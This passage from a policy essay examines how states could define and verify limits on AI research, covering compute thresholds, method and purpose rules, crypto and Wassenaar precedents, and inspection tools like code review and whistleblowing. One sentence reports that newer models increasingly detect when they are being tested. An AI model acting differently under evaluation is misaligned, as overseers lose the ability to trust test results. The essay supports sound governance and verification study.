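However, how dramatic a method looks depends on the size of the experiment. An official judging the transformer from small models would have seen a saving of 8 or 29 times, depending on the accuracy required, while the later saving may have been in the hundreds. Savings also combine unpredictably. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the changes separately and multiplied the results, they got a gain of 21.7 times over the LSTM, but applying all the changes at once gave a gain of only 7.9 times. Officials who approved methods one at a time therefore couldn't calculate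 the joint effect by multiplying the individual savings.

A rule about algorithms might also miss much of the progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, a recent open model, with improvements in publicly available training text over roughly the same years. In their small-scale experiments, the better text mattered more. They call it naive to conclude that the work on models was unimportant, and small experiments would understate methods that help more at scale. Still, a team that wrote a better filter for web pages might bring a forbidden capability closer without changing an algorithm. Scher includes reviews of training data among his ways of checking limits on research, which suggests that a rule on methods may have to cover data too.

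### Purpose and conditions

A rule based on purpose would permit research meant to make AI safer and forbid research meant to make it more powerful. Measuring compute or efficiency would not help an inspector apply this rule, because two teams with different aims can run the same code. The inspector would have to rely on proposals, internal messages and interviews, and researchers would quickly learn to describe their work as safety research.

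A rule about conditions limits how researchers work but not what they study. Examples in Scher's catalogue include full-time auditors inside laboratories, controlled work environments, and a requirement that researchers register their plans before starting. He compares the auditors to the inspectors the American nuclear regulator has stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor doesn't have to judge how dangerous an experiment is to check whether the team registered it. But a nuclear plant is hard to hide, whereas Barnett's figures suggest that a good deal of AI research could be done on eight chips in an office that no auditor visits. Someone also has to decide which laboratories must meet the conditions, and the obvious criteria are compute, capability and method.

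### One project under five rules

Suppose a university team invents a model design that learns from less data and is also easier to interpret. The numbers here are invented. Training a language model takes roughly

6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens)

operations, where parameters are the adjustable values in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. With an ordinary design, a model with a billion parameters needs 20 billion tokens to reach a certain level of skill, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The new design needs only 5 billion tokens and 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and eight H100s finish the job in about an hour. The researchers can also trace how the model reaches many of its answers. They now want to train a version with 70 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens, which would take about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

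| Rule | The small experiment | The larger run | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Allowed without a report | Needs approval in advance | The number of operations |
| Capability | Allowed, because the model can do little | Unknown until somebody trains and tests the model | Test results |
| Method | Probably restricted | Probably restricted | Whether a fourfold saving is "dramatic" |
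| Purpose | Allowed if the team wants to understand models, forbidden if it wants cheaper training | The same | What the team says, and whether officials believe it |
| Conditions | Forbidden in an open university laboratory if the rule covers such small experiments, allowed at a monitored site | Allowed at a monitored site | Where and how the team works |

Even if everyone agreed on the facts of this project, whether it was permitted would depend on which rule the states had chosen. States that combined several rules in one agreement would have to decide which one prevails. The draft treaty combines rules on compute and method, so the small experiment would be legal as a training run but might be illegal as research. Scher and colleagues have this kind of discovery in mind. They observe that people learn from far less data than today's AI does, and take this as a sign that much more efficient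 algorithms remain to be found.

### Why safety research and capability research overlap

The new design has one benefit for safety and another for capability, and often a single property provides both. A model that reliably does what its users ask is easier to control and is also a better product. Researchers who can see why a model fails can fix the failure, whether it is a lie or a mistake in arithmetic.

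Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a documented case. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI systems follow human wishes that are hard to write down. It also made chatbots much more useful, and Barnett, in a study of compute, counts it among the techniques behind algorithmic progress after pretraining. Constitutional AI has a similar history. Anthropic introduced it to make models less harmful by having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Gundlach and colleagues list it among "capability-enabling methods", which make a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient.

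A rule based on purpose would probably have permitted both techniques, but a rule against methods that make general-purpose AI more capable might have forbidden them, leaving developers with models that were less useful and harder to control.

People who want limits can reply that a rule only has to block the most dangerous work and can leave mixed cases alone, so it doesn't have to separate safety from capability. There is some evidence for this. If two changes produced 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, a rule that blocked only those two would have prevented most of the progress they measured.

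But officials would have had to recognise both changes in time. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, so a reviewer in 2017 could reasonably have classed it as research on a specific application, which the draft treaty encourages. The other change was a better way to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more text. A reviewer might have mistaken it for routine measurement.

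States could try to avoid this by allowing small experiments and reviewing a method before anyone uses it in a large run. If a method helps mainly at scale, the review would come before most of the benefit. Review would have helped less with a method whose advantage was already obvious on eight chips, because the team might have published it before asking to scale it up. The review would work better if researchers had to keep their results confidential until it was over, but that would restrict publication as well as computation.

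### When cryptography was a munition

Governments have tried to control computing knowledge before. Until 1996, the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, so anyone exporting encryption software needed a licence. In June 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, submitted an encryption program called Snuffle and papers explaining it to the State Department. Officials told him the source code was a munition and he would need a licence to publish it internationally.

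Bernstein sued, and in August 1997 a federal judge found the encryption rules to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before it occurs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. An appeals court agreed in May 1999 but withdrew its opinion later that year, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records, so the opinion set no binding precedent. The government had already moved most encryption from the munitions list to ordinary export controls in 1996, and in 2000 it dropped most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption.

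This boundary was fairly easy to apply, since an official can usually tell whether a program encrypts data. The rules failed mainly because the knowledge was already public and too many people needed it. Researchers had published the central ideas in the 1970s, and opponents of the rules printed encryption code in books and on T-shirts. Banks and online shops needed encryption to operate safely, and American companies complained that they had to sell weaker versions of their products abroad. A clear rule on AI methods could fail in the same way if the methods were already widely known and valuable. The comparison has limits, because the American rules governed exports and did not forbid research at home. Encryption also runs on any computer, while the most capable AI models take thousands of specialised chips to train.

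### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, about forty countries coordinate export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. In December 2013 its members added an entry on *intrusion software*, largely to stop companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. This is closer to a rule on AI research, because the members agreed on a goal and then had to describe a technique.

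The drafters defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to extract or change data, or modify the "standard execution path" of a program so that the program carried out instructions from outside. The drafters tried to protect research by leaving intrusion software itself uncontrolled. The controls applied to tools for creating, delivering or communicating with it, and to technology for developing it.

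Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) argued in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items* that the definition of intrusion software confused a technique with one of its uses. Changing how a program runs is an ordinary part of software engineering. Microsoft's Detours library exists to do this, and engineers use it to repair security holes, monitor software and find bugs. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself in the same way. Exempting intrusion software itself didn't help much, because the entry still controlled the tools that find weaknesses automatically, which security researchers share.

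Others in the industry agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert then at HackerOne, said the definition covered "the fundamental components of all vulnerability research", as the Internet Governance Project reports. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Symantec and FireEye complained that the definition included legitimate security products. The entry did cover some of the companies it was presumably aimed at. VUPEN, a French company that sold ways of breaking into software, said the controls applied to its products.

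The United States proposed its own version of the rule in 2015. According to SC Media, an American researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's software would have needed a licence before warning the company. Researchers who were not American citizens might have needed one to discuss a threat with colleagues in the same office. Cheri McGuire of Symantec objected that "security does not differentiate intent of use", which is also the difficulty with sorting AI research by purpose.

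The American government suspended its proposal and went back to the other members to renegotiate the entry, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS issues significant new export controls on certain cybersecurity items*. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) reports that in December 2017 the members agreed not to apply the controls on technology to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The members also exempted products limited to basic software updates. The American export control agency, BIS, issued a rule based on these changes in October 2021, almost eight years after the original entry.

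The amended entry still describes techniques, but it now exempts some of their uses. The exemption for disclosure protects people who share a flaw with those "responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation". An inspector can check this fairly easily, because it depends partly on whom the researcher told. An exemption for AI safety research could work similarly if researchers had to give their results to a named public body, which is easier to verify than a good motive. This requirement would not stop them from also using the results to build a more capable model.

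Bratus and colleagues had instead suggested controlling *exfiltration software*, which secretly sends data out of a computer without permission, because surveillance depends on it. This would have replaced a rule about methods with one about results, much as the American government later did for pathogens. But their definition still needed exceptions for permission and routine use, and they took about a page to explain why it would not cover online shopping, advertising or phone apps.

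The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement took four years to correct a few paragraphs. If the computation needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, it falls about 50-fold in four years.

### Is this harder than biology?

Compute gives AI research one advantage over biology. Two inspectors can measure it and agree on the result, and it roughly tracks how dangerous an experiment could be, whereas biologists have no equivalent quantity. A compute threshold goes out of date, but states can at least see when this happens and negotiate a new one.

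The rules that depend on results are probably harder to apply to AI than to biology. A reviewer of a virus experiment can ask whether the virus is likely to spread more easily, and in most of biology the answer is plainly no. American health officials referred only four projects for special review in more than seven years. The leading AI companies mainly aim to make general-purpose models more capable, and much of their research contributes to that at least slightly. A reviewer could therefore dismiss fewer projects as harmless and would have to argue about many more borderline ones, most of which would involve a lot of money for the companies.

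Research in both fields can have unexpected results. The scientists who made a vaccine-resistant mousepox virus were trying to control pests, and the inventors of the transformer were trying to translate sentences. The mousepox team knew what it had made once the experiment was over, but a team that tests a new AI method in a small experiment may still not know how much the method will help in a large one. Reviewers may therefore lack the relevant facts even after the research is done.

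Before they negotiate a boundary, governments could find out how often their experts would disagree. They could give reviewers in several countries the same hundred AI projects, including some borderline ones, ask each reviewer to apply the same draft rule, and compare the verdicts.

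## What inspectors could detect, with and without a boundary

Even if reviewers in every country classified the same hundred projects identically, inspectors would still have to find real projects and collect evidence about them. Scher's June 2026 catalogue of 28 mechanisms does not specify what research the states would forbid, so it is a good test of how much inspectors could detect without a research boundary.

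Scher groups the mechanisms by target:

- Eight would find or deter covert projects. They include whistleblower programmes, interviews and international search warrants.
- Twelve would monitor organisations that have declared themselves, through code reviews, resident auditors and records, among other things.
- Five would check what declared chips are doing.
- Three would stop people from building AI systems that can do AI research, or stop such systems and the methods behind them from spreading.

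Within each group, Scher informally ranks the mechanisms by their benefits and drawbacks. The drawbacks include lost privacy and the engineering still to be done. The benefits depend on how well a mechanism would work against secret state projects, established companies that mostly obey the law, and academics with few resources. Whistleblowing, code review by AI, and reviews of training runs for new methods rank first in the first three groups, respectively. The rankings are one researcher's opinion, and he left out the options he found least promising. He also lists five mechanisms that only support verification, such as having national leaders tell their staff to report illegal projects.

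### What inspectors need before they start

The table sorts some of the mechanisms by how much states must agree on before inspectors can use them. Scher does not sort them this way, and different wording in a treaty could move a mechanism to another row.

| What states must agree on | Examples | What inspectors can report without a research boundary | What a boundary adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scope rule | Record-keeping, locating chips, resident auditors who only observe | Whether a laboratory disclosed what it had to | Grounds for objecting to work that the laboratory did disclose |
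| A research boundary | Code review, review of research plans, software that classifies how people use AI | A description of the work | A verdict |
| A way to collect leads, and later a boundary | Whistleblowing, interviews, model evaluations | Something to investigate | Grounds for making somebody stop |

Even the first row involves some judgement about danger. Scher would make "high-risk" organisations declare themselves, which he defines as those relatively likely to do important forbidden research. Taken literally, this definition means that states must decide what to forbid before anyone can say who must open their records. In practice this hardly matters for the largest companies, because OpenAI and Anthropic, which Scher gives as examples, would be on the list under almost any rule. The definition would cause more trouble for a university group that studies how to train models on less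 data.

### Keeping records

Suppose a laboratory develops a method that trains a model to the same level of skill with half the computation. A record-keeping rule would require the lab to keep meeting notes, code changes and a log of what its chips did, and to hand over whatever inspectors ask for. An inspector asks for the chip log and sees a training run that finished in half the usual time, then asks for the code and finds the new method.

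If the records are complete, the laboratory has kept the rule, and the inspector can only describe the method in her report. If the code is missing, she can report a breach. Scher also suggests comparing records with products, so she can become suspicious if the laboratory releases a model that the logged work doesn't explain. He expects laboratories to accept record-keeping more easily than they would accept resident auditors, but he considers it weaker evidence. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise warns that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

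Inspectors can check one kind of record by adding it up. In *compute accounting*, which Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre lists everything its chips did, and inspectors confirm the entries and work out whether the remaining time would be enough for a forbidden run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s running for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. At the speed that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues assumes, a training run at its upper limit of 10^24 FLOP takes about 270,000 chip-hours. As a share of the total, this is

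270,000 ÷ 7,200,000 ≈ 3.7%.

Inspectors who can account for 97% of the chip-hours can rule out a secret run of that size. They would have to account for more than 99.96% to rule out one at the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. The site is hypothetical, but the calculation shows that the difficulty of inspection depends heavily on where states set the threshold.

### Reviewing code

Suppose that inspectors never see the code. Instead, an AI system, as Scher proposes, screens the code, experiment logs and research documents, and passes on only what bears on compliance. The system detects that the laboratory has changed its training procedure and finds nothing similar in the published literature. Whether it should report this depends on the rule. If the laboratory may use only techniques on an approved list, the system can report a breach at once. If the treaty forbids methods that "dramatically"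 reduce computation, the system has to estimate the reduction, perhaps by running an experiment, and then decide whether it is dramatic, a question it will probably pass to a person.

Without a boundary, the system cannot identify which findings are relevant to compliance. It could send the inspectors nothing, or it could send them everything unusual, which would expose the laboratory's secrets.

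The wording of a restriction matters even when monitoring software looks only at chip activity. Training a model and running a finished one leave different patterns in power use and memory traffic, so software could look for that difference if a treaty banned all new training. Scher warns that most realistic restrictions would be harder to check, because "ease of classification depends on how restrictions are defined". A more efficient training method and an ordinary one could look identical from outside the chip. Restrictions on training data raise the same problem. Scher suggests replacing a ban on "better data" with limits that inspectors can measure, such as a cap on the amount of AI-generated text.

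Reviewing research plans has an advantage over reviewing code because it happens before the experiment. If a laboratory must register its plans and have them approved, a forbidden experiment means that either the reviewers misjudged the plan or the laboratory bypassed the process. The laboratory cannot easily claim that it misunderstood the rule. But reviewers have to predict where the research will lead, which Scher concedes is inherently hard.

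### Following up a report

A whistleblower can prompt an investigation without knowing exactly what the rule is. Suppose an engineer tells inspectors that her colleagues have been testing a new training method on a cluster the company has not declared. The inspectors can question the company, interview her colleagues and visit the site. If they find an undeclared cluster, the company has broken the scope rule. If the cluster was declared, the inspectors need a research boundary to object to the training method.

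The boundary also affects whether a researcher reports a project at all, since she is more likely to report one she knows is illegal than one that merely worries her. This is one reason Scher wants someone to explain the rules to researchers. He points to the American securities regulator's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such rewards depend on penalties, which require a rule that someone has broken.

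*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the survey by Baker and colleagues, describes how inspectors could respond to an ambiguous lead. They could first ask for clarification, then investigate, demand closer inspection, have the site temporarily shut down, and finally impose partial penalties. A scope rule could justify the first two steps, but the last two would be hard to defend without a boundary, because the company would want to know what it had done wrong.

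Interviews follow the same pattern, although their designers must choose how broad to make the questions. Baker and colleagues would limit them to a narrow, agreed range so that employees don't reveal company secrets. Narrow questions work well for checking compliance with a rule but less well for learning what is dangerous, as METR found with its questionnaire.

Model evaluations are also more informative under a halt. AI models should then stop improving, so an unexpectedly good result suggests that somebody has found a better method or used forbidden chips. A good result proves little without a halt, because everyone expects models to improve. Even under a halt, Scher would treat an unexpectedly good result only as a reason to investigate, partly because newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

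### Recording first and judging later

Some engineers want to separate collecting evidence from judging it. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes *network taps*, devices that record the data passing between chips. The site's operator commits to the records in advance, and inspectors later examine a random sample on computers with no outside connection. The records could help show whether the chips were training a model or running one, or whether they ran only approved models. The method in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) also produces raw evidence of what chips did and leaves checks for accuracy and compliance to a later stage.

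States could install the equipment and start recording while they argued about the boundary, which supports the case for transparency first. Baker and colleagues think the infrastructure for testing AI models, data and code could be "rule-agnostic". Whatever the rule, inspectors must first establish which models, data and code somebody used. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) draws a similar lesson from arms treaties. It recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority for states to fill its gaps quickly once they have the political will.

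Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* notes that some tools can check several rules while others are tied to a single claim. Amodo's engineers therefore want governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most. Old records also can't be used to check a new rule if they omit what the rule covers. A log of computation, for example, would not show that a laboratory had bought a better set of training exercises.

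Somebody must then examine the records, and Baker and colleagues consider three options. Fixed software tests protect secrets by revealing very little, perhaps only "pass" or "fail", but their designers must know in advance what to look for. Human auditors can follow up on surprises, but each intermediate result they see may expose a secret. AI auditors could also follow up on surprises, and their operators could wipe their memory afterwards, but nobody knows when they will be reliable enough.

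Fixed tests work well when states have agreed on a clear boundary between permitted and prohibited research. Free investigation by auditors is better suited to monitoring meant to learn what is dangerous. A state may accept fixed tests but refuse free investigation, even though both use the same recording equipment. Before states agree on a boundary, it is therefore easier to collect evidence than to get permission to examine it.

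### The rules that the studies assume

Most studies of verification have to assume some rule before they can say how to check it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart chose three goals, without claiming they were the best ones: locating AI chips, confirming that nobody was conducting a training run above an agreed size, and confirming that evaluations of AI models were authentic. They used the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger because it was unclear how to classify future AI development as dangerous or safe. Their survey shows that engineers can do a lot of work on verification without a boundary based on danger, but that they still need some definite rule.

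Baker and colleagues cover a wider range of rules, provided the rules can be expressed as measurable properties of models, data or code. Their examples include testing leading models for risks to international security, halting work on models with unmanageable risks, and disclosing how much computation went into a model. They do not assess whether a technical rule would achieve its purpose. They consider only activity that uses thousands of AI chips for several months, which excludes most early tests of new ideas.

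*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, starts from safety commitments that the two countries would share. It examines how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses checks based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. A checkable claim doesn't have to divide research into permitted and forbidden projects. A government could claim that a certain model had passed an agreed test before its release.

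The first three studies in the table give fairly similar answers about what is ready. The entry for Shih and colleagues is less specific.

| Study | Commitments it assumes | Ready now or within about a year | Still needs development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Known chip locations, no training runs above an agreed size, authentic evaluations | A register of chips, physical inspections, whistleblower programmes, interviews | Secure location checks built into chips, proof that inspectors tested the right model |
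| Baker and colleagues | Measurable rules on large-scale AI | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, national intelligence | Chip security features, network taps, sensors |
| Scher | A ban on some AI research | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence gathering, signed statements by employees | Most checks on what chips are doing |
| Shih and colleagues | Safety commitments shared by the United States and China | Varies, because the mechanisms differ in maturity | Research, testing and talks with authorities and industry to find arrangements that both countries accept |

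The methods that are ready now rely mainly on people, and most of them can start before states agree on a boundary. Signed statements are an exception, since an employee can hardly swear that no forbidden research is under way if nobody has defined what is forbidden. The technical methods are taking longer to develop. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought secure checks built into chips were at least two years away. Scher's 2026 catalogue still lists checks on chip use among the methods that need significant research before they can be used.

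The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* considers one workable technical scheme, which needs special hardware in data centres and a shared data centre whose security both sides have verified. These would take time to build, and governments could negotiate a boundary in the meantime. Waiting for a boundary before funding the engineers would delay monitoring.

Export controls may provide a quicker trial. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, look for checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. These would show whether chips are where they should be, whether their users are legitimate, and whether anyone is using them for prohibited purposes. The last check needs a list of prohibited purposes, but the American government can write one on its own. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods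 could later help monitor international agreements.

### Projects that nobody declares

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. A covert project could use them to run experiments and to run AI systems that do the research themselves.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide chip control into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, tracking new chips, and finding undeclared ones. As forbidden work comes to need fewer chips, they expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first and the other two tasks to remain feasible. Investigators can still detect most facilities with 10,000 H100s or more, mainly from satellite images, if nobody has tried to hide them. Below that size, detection becomes much harder. The 10,000 figure comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

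A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's upper training limit in just over a day. Researchers could have developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's study with eight H100s.

A boundary would not make such small clusters easier to find, but it might make people less willing to join a covert project. Scher guesses that if states made frontier AI research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, as companies obeyed the law and investors left, though he calls this figure speculative. It is also of little use for predicting what would happen if a government ordered its own scientists to continue, since that government would not prosecute them.

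Against such a government, inspectors would depend mostly on foreign intelligence and on people willing to talk. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini. Suppose that each person on a project of GPT-4's size had a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The 1% is invented. The chance that at least one person would report it is

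1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%.

With 20 people, the chance falls to about 18%. Real colleagues influence each other, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But if AI systems take over most of the research, a project will need fewer people and whistleblowing will become less reliable. Scher notes that a covert project would then need chips but hardly any human experts.

If inspectors reviewed all training code on declared clusters, a hidden discovery would be less valuable, because they could stop anyone from using a new forbidden method on most of the world's large machines. Scher ranks this first among the ways to check declared chips. Reviewers would compare the code with known methods, which is easier than predicting danger, but they would still have to decide which new methods matter. The review would not cover training done entirely in a secret data centre.

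### What people have tried

Nobody has used any of the mechanisms proposed in these studies to enforce an international limit on AI research. Baker and colleagues, drawing partly on 18 expert interviews, found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect adversaries to be able to get around the chip-based methods until engineers make much more progress.

Many of the components have already been used elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff, and American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors for decades. Programmers already use AI to look for bugs, and cloud companies look for customers who are secretly mining cryptocurrency. AI companies run software that reads prompts and answers to find prohibited uses. Scher thinks these companies could add AI research to the list of prohibited uses without much trouble, but would find it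 very hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the software covered everything.

Some precedents are discouraging. The closest precedent for chips that run only approved models is digital rights management, which uses cryptography to stop people from copying films and software. It has a poor record. The CIA and the National Security Agency give their staff lie detector tests, though scientists have not established that such tests are reliable for screening.

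*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that no US federal law requires AI developers to tell the government about security incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The White House accord doesn't oblige companies to notify regulators either. In China, several agencies share oversight, and many of the best technical experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' most advanced models. Until this changes, the two governments may have little to report through the new incident channel between Washington and Beijing.

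### Inspection as a tool of repression

Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms to repress opponents, suppress legitimate research or spy on people far more than inspection requires. The risk varies greatly by mechanism. A whistleblower channel collects only what people choose to report, while software on researchers' work computers collects much more. Monitoring how people use AI could be the most intrusive, since it would involve reading the prompts of everyone who used the monitored chips to find the few doing forbidden research. A government could then use the same monitoring software to look for its critics.

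A precise boundary would give researchers some protection, because inspectors would have to point to a forbidden activity to justify a search. A vague boundary, such as a ban on "dangerous AI research", could do more harm than none, because it might let officials prosecute someone for studying how the police use AI. Under a scope rule alone, nobody goes to prison for their choice of research topic, but officials can collect a lot of information without explaining what they suspect.

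Baker and colleagues suggest several safeguards. Inspectors would look only at very large computing projects, and their equipment would let very little information leave the site. If the equipment could also shut down chips, several parties would have to approve its use. Scher suggests that an international judge whom the host country has accepted should approve search warrants.

Scher includes research into better lie detectors among his eight measures against covert projects, but ranks it seventh. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing the technology because governments could abuse it. A reliable lie detector would make interviews far more useful to inspectors, but secret police could use it too.

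Some safeguards could also weaken inspections. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors. But a researcher who knows about a secret state project is unlikely to mention it in front of an official from that state.
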